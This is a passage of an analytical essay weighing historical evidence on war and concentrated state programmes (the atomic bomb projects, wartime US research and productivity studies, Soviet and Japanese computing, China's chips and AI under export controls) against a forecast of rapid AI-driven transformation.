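Soviet physicists quickly saw the importance of fission. In 1940 Yuli Khariton calculated that a reactor would need 2.5 tons of uranium oxide and 15 tons of heavy water. The Soviet Union had almost none of either. *An Early History of Heavy Water* relates that his colleague Igor Kurchatov sent assistants to buy uranium compounds from photographic shops.

The German invasion interrupted the work in 1941. The physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to warn Stalin about Western research, and the government started a small programme under Kurchatov. By March 1943 Kurchatov was reading reports from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied on the British and later the American bomb work. The Soviet Union then had only two or three kilograms of heavy water, so Kurchatov chose graphite for his first reactor, the substitute that German physicists had wrongly rejected.

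Even with Fuchs's reports, Kurchatov had no reactor when the war ended. After the Potsdam conference and the bombing of Hiroshima in the summer of 1945, Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of the programme. The first reactor started on 25 December 1946, sixteen months later, and the first bomb test followed in August 1949.

The change in 1945 is the best evidence from the four countries that priority matters, because the Soviet programme had Kurchatov and its spies both before and after. But other things changed too. Peace freed workers and factories, and Soviet troops captured around 100 tons of uranium in Germany. Mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia later supplied much more. German specialists such as Günter Wirths helped produce uranium metal.

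Espionage clearly helped the Soviet programme. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) cites a report in which the heads of Kurchatov's laboratory said that they already had enough data to design plants for three of the four methods known abroad. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. The Soviet spy network in Canada was less useful. It obtained a sample of uranium-233, another fissile material, but *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) concludes that the network found nothing directly relevant to weapon design.

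Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The Soviet programme took four years from Stalin's order to the first test, so without spies it might have taken five or six. The Manhattan Project took just under three. Both countries needed about two years and eight months to get from their first reactor to their first test. The Soviet Union lost most of its extra time before the first reactor, when it was still collecting uranium and learning to make pure graphite, neither of which stolen designs could supply.

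After Hiroshima, Stalin also knew that a bomb would work, so he was not gambling as Roosevelt had been. His government still kept a second route open by founding a laboratory in December 1945 to develop a heavy water reactor, according to *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), but that reactor started only in April 1949. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which suggests that they could have designed the first one without help, but more slowly.

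Prisoners did much of the construction and mining for the Soviet programme. Wellerstein cites a second-hand estimate that 600,000 people worked on it, about 0.35 percent of the population, which is close to the American share. Forced labour let the state keep workers at dangerous and remote sites, whereas American workers could leave and often did. Forced labour made up for a lack of machinery and decent housing, but it could not replace skilled chemists or engineers. The government continued the programme through the famine of 1946–47, which killed around a million people.

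### What four cases can establish

The programmes with more resources mostly also had higher priority and more scientific skill. The United States ranked highest on all three, partly because Nazi persecution had driven many leading physicists there. Japan had few resources and gave the work little priority. With four countries and at least as many possible causes, nobody can calculate how much each cause contributed to the outcomes.

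Britain had a strong motive to build a bomb, and its scientists did important early theoretical work. But Gosling writes that the country lacked the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival. Without enough spare industry, it accepted American leadership and sent its scientists to join the project.

The Soviet case shows that a state with a damaged economy can concentrate enough resources to build a very difficult device. This supports the concentration reply's claim about state power, but only for a device that another country had already built. The United States, which built the bomb first, was also the richest country and used under 1 percent of its output. None of the four programmes is an example of a poor or besieged country making such a breakthrough.

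Fear of a rival motivated the American and Soviet programmes. Scarcity did not start any of the four, and it helped end the Japanese one. These cases therefore give some support to the idea that war can concentrate research, but none to the idea that a general shortage of resources would do so.

The four bomb programmes are even weaker evidence about general progress. Wellerstein calculates that about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to produce fissile material and only 4 percent on Los Alamos. Most of the concentrated effort was construction, which is more relevant to building power stations or chip factories than to an intelligence explosion. Wellerstein (2013) notes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that almost every week somebody calls for a new Manhattan Project, for anything from cancer to solar power.

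The American government made a large effort against energy scarcity after the oil shock of 1973. The Congressional Research Service puts its spending on energy research at $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, compared with $22 billion for the Manhattan Project, and reports that most people consider the energy effort less successful. The Manhattan Project had one goal and one customer, the government, which hardly cared about the price. New energy technology had to be clean, reduce dependence on any one source and appeal to private buyers, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Energy spending was also less concentrated, peaking at 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share. More intense funding might have achieved more, but the new technology would still have had to compete with cheap oil once prices fell in the 1980s.

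## Statistical studies of war, research and productivity

Germany's synthetic nitrate and the American atomic bomb are evidence that a state at war can produce particular things. Economists have also tried to measure whether war speeds up technological progress in general, and their answers depend heavily on what they count.

### Ruttan's six technologies

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Ruttan (2006) studied six American technologies that spread to many industries: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the Internet and satellites. He argues that each would have arrived much later without military research and, above all, military orders. Few civilians want the first versions of a new machine because they are expensive, but armed forces buy them. Manufacturers then learn to make them more cheaply, until civilians can afford them.

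In the late 1940s it was doubtful that airlines would buy enough jets to repay the cost of designing one. Boeing solved that problem for its 707 airliner by winning an Air Force contract for a jet tanker, which refuels bombers in flight. The larger 747 grew out of a design for a military transport that lost a competition to Lockheed in 1965. Commercial nuclear power in the United States began with a type of reactor that the Navy had chosen for submarines.

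Histories like these show who paid, but not what would have happened without that money. Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, points out that civilians flew aeroplanes and airships before armies took an interest, and that German airships had carried about 40,000 passengers by 1914. He suggests that military money may have pushed aviation towards designs that suited war and away from better civilian ones. The airship is a weak example of this, because airlines between the wars could have bought airships and nearly all chose aeroplanes, but by then military money had already funded a lot of work on aeroplanes during the First World War.

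In January 1958 an army team launched the first American satellite on a rocket derived from a missile. Six weeks later, Project Vanguard launched another on a rocket descended from early weather research. Without the missile, the first American satellite might have been delayed by only six weeks. Vanguard was not wholly civilian, however, since a naval laboratory ran it.

Brauer also objects that Ruttan chose successes. The American missile-defence programme nicknamed Star Wars had produced no technology of this kind, and Ruttan left out the shipping container, which transformed trade. Someone who picked six civilian inventions could just as easily argue that growth requires peace.

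Ruttan did not expect military spending to produce another revolutionary technology without a major war, and he doubted that private firms had the patience to do it alone. AI is a partial counterexample because private companies have paid for most of its recent growth, although they built on decades of publicly funded research.

### The wartime research office

A natural experiment can provide stronger evidence than case histories. The American research effort in the Second World War was close to one, because spending was much higher in some places and fields than in others. Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of that effort in *America, Jump-Started*.

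Before World War II, the US federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 President Roosevelt set up a committee under Vannevar Bush, and in 1941 he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Most of the office's money went to universities and companies, which did the research under contract. The office signed over 2,200 contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for work on radar, rockets, early computing, vaccines, malaria treatments and the first stages of the atomic bomb project.

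Radar and penicillin, the office's best-known successes besides the bomb, both built on British work. In September 1940 British scientists brought the Americans a cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful short radio waves. The new Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used it to develop radar sets small enough for aircraft. Scientists at Oxford had shown that penicillin cured infections, and the American effort helped companies grow the mould in large tanks. The office also backed a failed attempt to make penicillin chemically.

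At the height of World War II, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or today. Part of that rise reflects a smaller total, since patent applications fell by about a quarter between 1940 and 1943, according to the Patent Office's historical counts.

Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county. For every cluster they worked out what share of the patents filed between 1941 and 1948 came from the office's funding. They then estimated, for each year from 1930 to 1970,

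ln(patents) = β × ln(funded share) + cluster's usual level + national level that year

where β can differ from year to year. A β above zero means that clusters with a larger funded share were filing more patents than usual compared with other clusters.

Until 1940, β stayed close to zero, so the clusters that later received more money had been growing no faster than the rest, a pattern economists call "parallel trends". β rose during the war, dipped when the contracts ended, and then climbed through the 1950s and 1960s. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no funding.

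Gross and Sampat also say that doubling a cluster's funded share was associated with 30 percent more patents by 1970. They seem to read this figure directly from β. Because both sides of the equation are logarithms, a β of 0.3 would mean that doubling the share multiplies patents by 2^0.3, a gain of about 23 percent, which is still large.

Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT and Harvard, changed the most. Its patents in communications technology, which includes radar, rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back afterwards. By 1965 they were more than ten times their pre-war level.

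The comparison is valid only if the funded clusters would not have pulled ahead anyway. Gross and Sampat note that the office chose projects to help win the war, with little thought for later sales. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it expected rockets to matter only in future wars. But it also looked for the best researchers, and parallel trends before 1940 do not rule out that electronics was about to grow rapidly wherever the best physicists worked.

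As a further check, they compared American patents with British and French ones. Relative to other fields, patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50 percent more in the United States than in the other two countries after the war. But the war had left Britain and France much poorer, which may have held them back most in expensive new fields such as electronics.

### Why the effect lasted and what patents miss

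The office closed soon after the war, so its funding can't directly explain the growth of the 1960s. Gross and Sampat found that later patents by the office's contractors explain little of that growth, and that patents building directly on its inventions explain none. Clusters with little government research after the war grew about as much as those with a lot. The growth most likely came from firms and skilled people attracting one another. New companies started in the funded clusters, existing ones moved research there, and inventors increasingly cited their neighbours' patents.

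This is the best evidence so far that a wartime research programme can have lasting effects. But some of the growth probably came from work that moved between clusters. Clusters that received only a little funding declined after the war, perhaps because inventors or companies moved their work to the leading ones. Comparing clusters can't show how much of the growth was new invention and how much was relocated.

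The gains came entirely from the 5 percent of counties that had filed the most patents in the 1930s, and mostly from electrical and electronic technology. The office strengthened existing centers of invention rather than creating new ones.

Patents are an imperfect measure of progress. They leave out secret weapons, published science that nobody patents, and much of the practical skill that factories acquire. A better way of treating shock may save many lives without appearing in patent records. Patent counts also do not measure total factor productivity, which rises when the economy produces more with the same labour and capital.

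### Field's productivity calculation

Field calculates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing rose by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941 and then fell by 1.40 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. If the earlier rate had continued, productivity in 1948 would have been about 24 percent higher than in 1941, but it was about 9 percent lower.

His formula is

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

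He measures output by the value that manufacturers added to their materials, adjusted for consumer prices. Labour is the number of workers multiplied by their weekly hours. Capital includes government-owned factories and machines, which added 8 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32 percent in 1948.

Capital grew by 6.75 percent a year, while output per hour hardly changed. If output per hour was exactly flat, Field's figures imply that output and hours each grew by about 2.1 percent a year. The formula then gives 0.3 × (2.1 − 6.75), or −1.4 percent. The measured decline therefore occurred because manufacturers had far more equipment but did not produce more per hour.

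A critic could reply that some government plants were useful only for making weapons and produced little in 1948. Leaving out all government-owned capital would reduce capital growth to about 3.9 percent a year. Productivity would still have fallen by about 0.5 percent a year, so government-owned capital can explain much of the decline but not all.

Field chose 1941 and 1948 because both were largely peacetime years. By December 1941 the United States had spent barely 5 percent of what it would spend on defence from 1940 to the end of the war. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, also estimates that manufacturing productivity fell 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. Together the two rates imply that productivity was about 18 percent lower in 1945 than in 1941, and that manufacturers had recovered roughly half the loss by 1948.

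### The price of a bomber

The wartime estimates are less certain because factories switched from making cars and refrigerators to making weapons. Field illustrates the problem with two heavy bombers, the B-24 and its successor, the B-29, which cost about three times as much.

Suppose a factory makes 300 B-24s one year and 100 B-29s the next, with the same workers and equipment. If one B-29 is worth three B-24s, output hasn't changed. If it is worth only two, output and productivity have both fallen by a third. The B-29 flew further, carried more bombs and had a pressurised cabin, but the value of these improvements couldn't be judged from market prices because only the government bought bombers. Officials lacked the data to estimate it and assumed that weapons prices were flat. In 1944, weapons and other munitions made up about 40 percent of manufacturing.

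The same example shows why many people believed that the war had raised productivity. The cost of each bomber fell as workers gained experience. When production switched to a new model, costs jumped and then fell again. Costs would have been falling in almost any month, even if the factory was no more efficient when it finished making the second model than when it finished the first.

Most of what the workers learned also applied only to one product. After the war the country stopped making most of these weapons, so knowing how to assemble a B-29 or weld a cargo ship quickly was of little use. Field adds that wartime managers hoarded scarce materials and production often stopped and started. Shortages of rubber and oil lowered productivity further.

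Field names the economist Robert Gordon as a continuing sceptic. In a 2016 history of American growth, Gordon argued that the war did much to raise productivity between the 1920s and the 1950s. He said that firms learned better methods under the pressure to produce, and that the government paid for machine tools and factories that private industry went on using. He also stressed that economy-wide output per hour did not fall back when military orders ended. Gordon and Field are partly measuring different things, since Gordon considers the whole economy. But Field replies that if learning in arms factories raised productivity, the gain should be easiest to find in manufacturing.

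Other evidence supports Field. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics concluded in 1946 that American manufacturing workers produced less per hour in 1919 than in 1914. In 1998, the economists Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro found that the military build-ups for the Korean and Vietnam wars and under President Reagan also lowered manufacturing productivity in their first years. The economic historian Vincent Geloso has supplied supporting data from Canada.

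Rockoff (2025) criticises Field more gently in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*. He accepts that few wartime production methods proved useful later, but suggests that success made engineers more confident and companies more willing to invest in them. His father, a rubber chemist, averaged 0.8 successful patents a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 afterwards. The later patents did not seem to use anything specific he learned in the war, and Rockoff thinks the increase came mainly from the growth of his father's employer. Confidence may well have mattered, but nobody has found a good way to measure it.

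### How both results can be true

The studies of the research office and of manufacturing reach opposite verdicts on the war, but they measure different activities over different periods.

| | Wartime research | Wartime production |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 40 to 50% more patents a year by 1970 in the most heavily funded clusters | Productivity fell by 1.40% a year |
| Measure | Patents | Output relative to labour and capital |
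| Coverage | Particular technologies in particular counties | All American manufacturing |
| Period | 1930 to 1970 | 1941 to 1948 |

Much of the conflict is a matter of timing, because patenting in the funded clusters took off in the 1950s, after Field's calculation ends. New technologies also take a long time to affect productivity. Ruttan notes that Thomas Edison was selling electric power systems by the late nineteenth century, but factory electrification had no measurable effect on productivity until well into the twentieth. Electronics could have followed a similar course.

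The research office was also small, costing well under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war. Its successes could not have offset the disruption of converting much of American industry to weapons production, at least not within a few years.

Researchers disagree about what caused the rapid growth between 1948 and 1973. Gross and Sampat suggest that wartime research may help to explain it. Field thinks most of its foundations were in place by 1941, because productivity had grown so fast in the 1930s. Neither study can settle the question, because patents do not translate directly into productivity and Field's dates exclude any later benefit from the wartime research.

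The delay is a serious problem for the concentration reply. The costs of mobilisation came at once, while the clearest gains from research came ten to twenty-five years later. A forecast that AI will transform the world within two decades leaves little time for such gains to arrive.

### When war divides scientists

The wartime research office benefited from British radar and from scientists who had fled Europe. The First World War, by contrast, hindered research by dividing scientists into hostile camps. Foreign journals were severely delayed, and conferences either stopped or admitted only one side. After the armistice, Allied scientists kept boycotting Germans and Austrians until the mid-1920s.

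Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the First World War's damage to science using papers from 160 leading journals and lists of university scientists from around the world. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent, compared with citations to research from home. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably did not know about the new work, rather than having read it and refused to cite it.

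Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in the same country whose fields had relied on research from different places. American biochemists had relied on the best research from what became the enemy camp, while American biologists had relied more on work done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. More generally, scientists cut off from leading foreign work produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

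Losing access to the best research did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers suffered at least twice the decline of those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. The result holds after excluding chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and after adjusting for how hard the war hit each country. The decline is relative, so it does not show how much the war reduced science as a whole.

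AI research also crosses borders, and a war between the United States and China could cut researchers off from each other's work in a similar way. Each government might then spend more on research but get less from each researcher. This loss is easy to overlook when studying the history of a single national programme.

### Whether defence research crowds out private research

A government that hires more scientists for defence may simply take them from companies. This is hard to test by comparing industries, because a government may fund an industry that is already growing or one that is in trouble. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, address the problem by predicting each industry's defence research funding from changes in total defence research. Those changes depend largely on international politics and much less on how any one industry is doing.

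Moretti and colleagues used data on industries in the world's richer countries and on individual French firms. In the 2019 version of their paper, they estimate that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research in an industry leads to 5 or 6 percent more privately funded research there. The extra private research raised productivity. Companies in the same industry in other countries also did more research.

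These findings are evidence against crowding out within an industry, but the extra scientists may still have come from other industries. The data also come from countries at peace, where higher pay could draw more people into research over several years. In a long war or a severe energy shortage, a government might need twice as many engineers immediately, while the army and power stations competed for the same people.

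The space race of the 1960s is another test of a large programme driven by rivalry. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley compared American counties that did space research with other counties. Gross and Sampat report that a 2022 draft found faster growth of manufacturing employment, output and productivity in the space counties, and a large economic return on public research. The more cautious version published in 2025 found that space research helped the industries involved, but by about as much as other kinds of government spending. That would mean the programme was worthwhile but not a special source of growth.

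### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 has led to both fast invention and heavy scientific losses in Ukraine. Ukraine's drone industry was small before the invasion, but by 2024 officials put its output at around two million drones a year. Soldiers told manufacturers which models Russian jamming had defeated, and engineers changed the radio frequencies or the software. Both armies later began to guide some drones through thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt.

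This is an impressive example of what a country under attack can do by concentrating its effort. But the drones relied heavily on cheap commercial parts, many of them from China, and foreign governments helped pay for the war. Ukraine was adapting technology that a functioning world economy could still supply.

Meanwhile, Ukraine's wider research system shrank. The economist Gaétan de Rassenfosse and two colleagues surveyed about 2,500 Ukrainian scientists in late 2022 and found that 18.5 percent had left the country. The most active researchers were especially likely to have left, and many who stayed had less time for research. Some of those abroad have continued their work and may return, so science has not lost them completely. The Ukrainian economy also shrank by more than a quarter in 2022. Counting new drone designs would give a very misleading picture of technology in the country as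 a whole.

### How far the American case applies

Most of the evidence that war helps research comes from the United States, which was richer and safer than any other major power in the Second World War. Rockoff notes that American consumers bought more in every year of the war than in 1940, despite rationing. Unemployment fell from 10.9 percent in May 1940 to 1.5 percent in August 1945, so the country could expand both research and arms production partly by hiring unemployed people.

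A world short of energy might also have many people out of work, but it would struggle to employ them because new jobs in factories or laboratories need power and equipment. A government can't make up for an energy shortage by ordering everyone to work harder, as it can with a slump in demand.

The low cost of the wartime research office is more encouraging, because even a much poorer country could spend a similar share of its income on research. But the gains came in counties that already had strong universities, firms and inventors, and a country that had lost these to war or poverty could not get the same result from the same contracts.

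The Soviet Union built special towns for military and scientific research, known as science cities. Gross and Sampat cite a study by Helena Schweiger and two colleagues, which found that these towns still have better-educated people, higher incomes and more patents. This suggests that concentrated research can have lasting effects in a poorer country too. Yet growth across the Soviet economy slowed sharply from the 1970s, despite the science cities and a huge military research budget.

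*Economics of the Second World War*, the introduction to a group of articles on Field's book, proposes testing his findings on other countries and says the American case was probably not an anomaly. Few other countries will provide as clean a test as the United States, because bombing and occupation destroyed both factories and records. American manufacturing lost productivity even though its factories were safe and the country had plenty of coal, oil and food. A country fighting a war with less coal, oil and food would probably lose more productivity, even if its research on a few urgent problems went well.

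## State programmes in computing, chips and AI

The Soviet Union and Japan tried to catch up with the United States in computing through large state programmes, but neither succeeded. China is now making a similar attempt with far more money, while American export controls limit the chips and machines it can buy.

### The Soviet copy of IBM

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Soviet factories made many kinds of computer that could not share programs or equipment, and the Communist Party's leaders were hearing that the country was falling further behind. They decided to copy IBM's design in a programme called Ryad, or "row". The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a memorandum from the early 1970s, explains that the leaders hoped copying would save time and money.

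The date of the decision is unclear. The official history gives December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with five East European countries to share the work. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision at least five years earlier. If so, organising the joint programme took longer than the entire Manhattan Project.

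According to the CIA memorandum, Ryad was at least three years behind schedule, and large-scale production was still several years away. *RYAD*, a post on the Scanalyst forum, reports that the Soviet bloc eventually installed more than 15,000 of the machines, but few were fully compatible with IBM's and many were unreliable. IBM had replaced System/360 with a newer family in 1970.

Critics blame the decision to copy IBM. Soviet engineers had designed a fast computer of their own, the BESM-6, in the 1960s, but under Ryad many designers had to follow IBM instead. A participant defends the choice on the Russian Virtual Computer Museum website, saying that Soviet engineers already knew almost everything in IBM's design except the eight-bit byte, which they needed to exchange data with the IBM machines that dominated the world market.

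Poor manufacturing probably did more harm than copying, because an original Soviet design would have needed the same unreliable components. The factories were also under little pressure from customers to build better machines. Time reported that the Soviet State Bank, the largest in the world, had no modern computer system for processing cheques, and that shops did not use computers to track their stock.

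The Soviet atomic bomb was also close to a copy, and it succeeded. But a state needs only a few bombs, and they remain dangerous even if a rival has better ones. Computers are useful only if factories can make thousands of reliable ones, and a copy that arrives eight years late is obsolete.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI. The project chose logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules, rather than the list of steps in an ordinary program, and the machine works out the conclusions. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and a rule defining "grandmother", the machine can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. The engineers planned to make this fast by running many processors in parallel.

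Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project cost 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) and employed about 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Most were on loan from computer companies. They built working machines, but hardly anyone wanted them. The ministry gave the software away and still found few users, according to the Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*.

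Evaluations of the project differ because they use different standards. Three of them describe achievements other than the AI that the ministry had wanted. Tokyo Weekender counts 382 patents and 2,371 technical reports and memoranda, and cites a committee that credited the project with great advances in parallel processing. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, by Treleaven, singles out the planning, which brought together Japan's leading experts and gave industry a shared view of the future. A New York Times article from June 1992, reproduced by Watkins, says that the project trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

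Tokyo Weekender partly blames lifetime employment for the Japanese programme's missed goals, saying it held back young innovators. That can't be the whole explanation, because the American military's Strategic Computing programme spent about $1 billion over the same period and also missed its AI goals. Both programmes faced two problems that had little to do with national culture. Ordinary processors, which sold in the millions, improved so quickly that specialised machines lost their advantage, and AI eventually advanced through systems that learn from large amounts of data rather than through hand-written rules.

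Neither Japan nor the United States was short of resources. Japan's project was fairly small compared with IBM, which spent several times as much on research in a single year, but a bigger budget for logic programming would probably have funded more work on the wrong method. The Manhattan Project reduced the risk of choosing a wrong method by paying for several ways of making bomb material. It also had a clear test of success, which a programme to create machine intelligence lacks.

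### China's chip industry under export controls

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It later tightened the rules, extending them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. These controls are the closest current match to the case described in the concentration reply.

China began paying for its own chip industry well before the US export controls. Its main national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $95 billion in total. Local governments and state banks have added much more.

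Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, still makes far fewer of them than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In units equal to one Nvidia H100, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output would be under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Even that output relies on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and most of the rest will use memory that Huawei stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

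Manufacturing is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor. Taiwan's TSMC takes about three months for similar chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion. Its assumptions about Huawei are more generous, but it still has Huawei's output falling from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. Both comparisons understate China's total because other Chinese firms make AI chips too. One is Cambricon, described in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, though it depends on the same scarce memory and factory space.

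Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This takes more electricity, but electricity is plentiful in China, which generates more than twice as much as the United States. The approach has limits because chips that are far apart in a large system spend more time waiting for data from one another.

### The attempt to build an EUV machine

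Chipmakers print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. An EUV machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the light. Extremely precise mirrors then focus it. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it, some under false names. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers. Recruits from abroad could get signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates take lithography machines apart to learn how to copy the components.

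The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips in 2019. China could be faster because it knows the method works and has people who helped build ASML's machine. The Soviet bomb programme similarly had American results to copy. But China lacks mirrors as good as those of ASML's German supplier, Zeiss.

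More recent evidence is less encouraging for China. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, puts its power at just over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon, notes that state-funded projects are under pressure to announce results. The Shenzhen machine may be more advanced than what Langdao Silex showed, but people outside the programme cannot check this.

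China has made more progress with the older deep ultraviolet method, which prints larger circuits. Its factories have begun producing deep ultraviolet machines, according to Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts the rate at five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

### Doing more with fewer chips

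The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for needing less computing power than its rivals. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the first US export controls. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

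DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek also used less precise arithmetic, compressed the model's record of earlier text to save memory, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved over slow links. According to Inc. Russia, the company says that V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory for that record as the previous generation.

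This looks like induced innovation, since the methods save memory and communication, which the controls had made scarce. But Google researchers had already developed the technique of using only part of a model at a time, and every AI company wants cheaper computing. Because DeepSeek published its methods, they help to close the gap only until American rivals with more chips adopt them.

Software has not ended DeepSeek's dependence on foreign hardware. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

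### How far Chinese models are behind

Several groups have measured the gap in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks and publishes its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for AI standards, tests a wider range of skills. Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

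| Test | Chinese model | Gap to the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 3% lower score |

Each gap is the number of months between the release of an American model and the later release of a Chinese model that performs about as well. AISI found gaps of 6 to 10 months in most of 2025, so Chinese models had been catching up on cyber tasks. But AISI warns that its result does not apply to other skills, and that Chinese developers may not be able to repeat the large jump that American models made in April 2026. In July, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, performed well below the latest leading models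 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The LiveBench result makes the gap look smaller than it is. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 out of 100 and the best American one 83.4, so DeepSeek's lost about 14 percent more points.

The gap may be growing, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it could reach nine months. The United States had restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in other Asian countries, which reportedly led the Chinese developer Zhipu to delay new models. American developers had also made it harder to distill their models, which means training another model on their answers. Several Chinese laboratories deny that they depend on distillation.

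A lag of four to eight months is surprisingly short given the shortage of Chinese chips. If hardware and software together improve training about 11-fold a year, as recent trends suggest, that lag is equivalent to training with a half to a fifth of the effective computing power. Huawei's output is about 1/25 of Nvidia's. Chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls, rented abroad or smuggled must account for much of the difference, so the short lag is weak evidence of what China could do if it were completely cut off.

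### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it

IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) argues that the blockade sped up China's push for chip independence, citing the EUV prototype. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures have also raised doubts about whether the controls are useful. But Reuters' sources for the prototype said that restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and held back Huawei's production of advanced chips.

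Both can be right. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which probably drew money and engineers into chipmaking. Epoch AI describes how the effect could grow as Chinese AI companies find faults in Huawei's software and Huawei fixes them. But these AI companies have less computing power today than they would if they could buy chips freely, and they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

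Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, but some of its present effort would have happened anyway, since its chip fund dates from 2014 and its drive to recruit foreign experts from 2019. On the current evidence, the controls have slowed Chinese AI overall while redirecting Chinese research towards chips and efficiency. They could still speed up Chinese chipmaking if domestic machines reach mass production in the 2030s, but that would be late for a forecast that expects a singularity within a decade or two.

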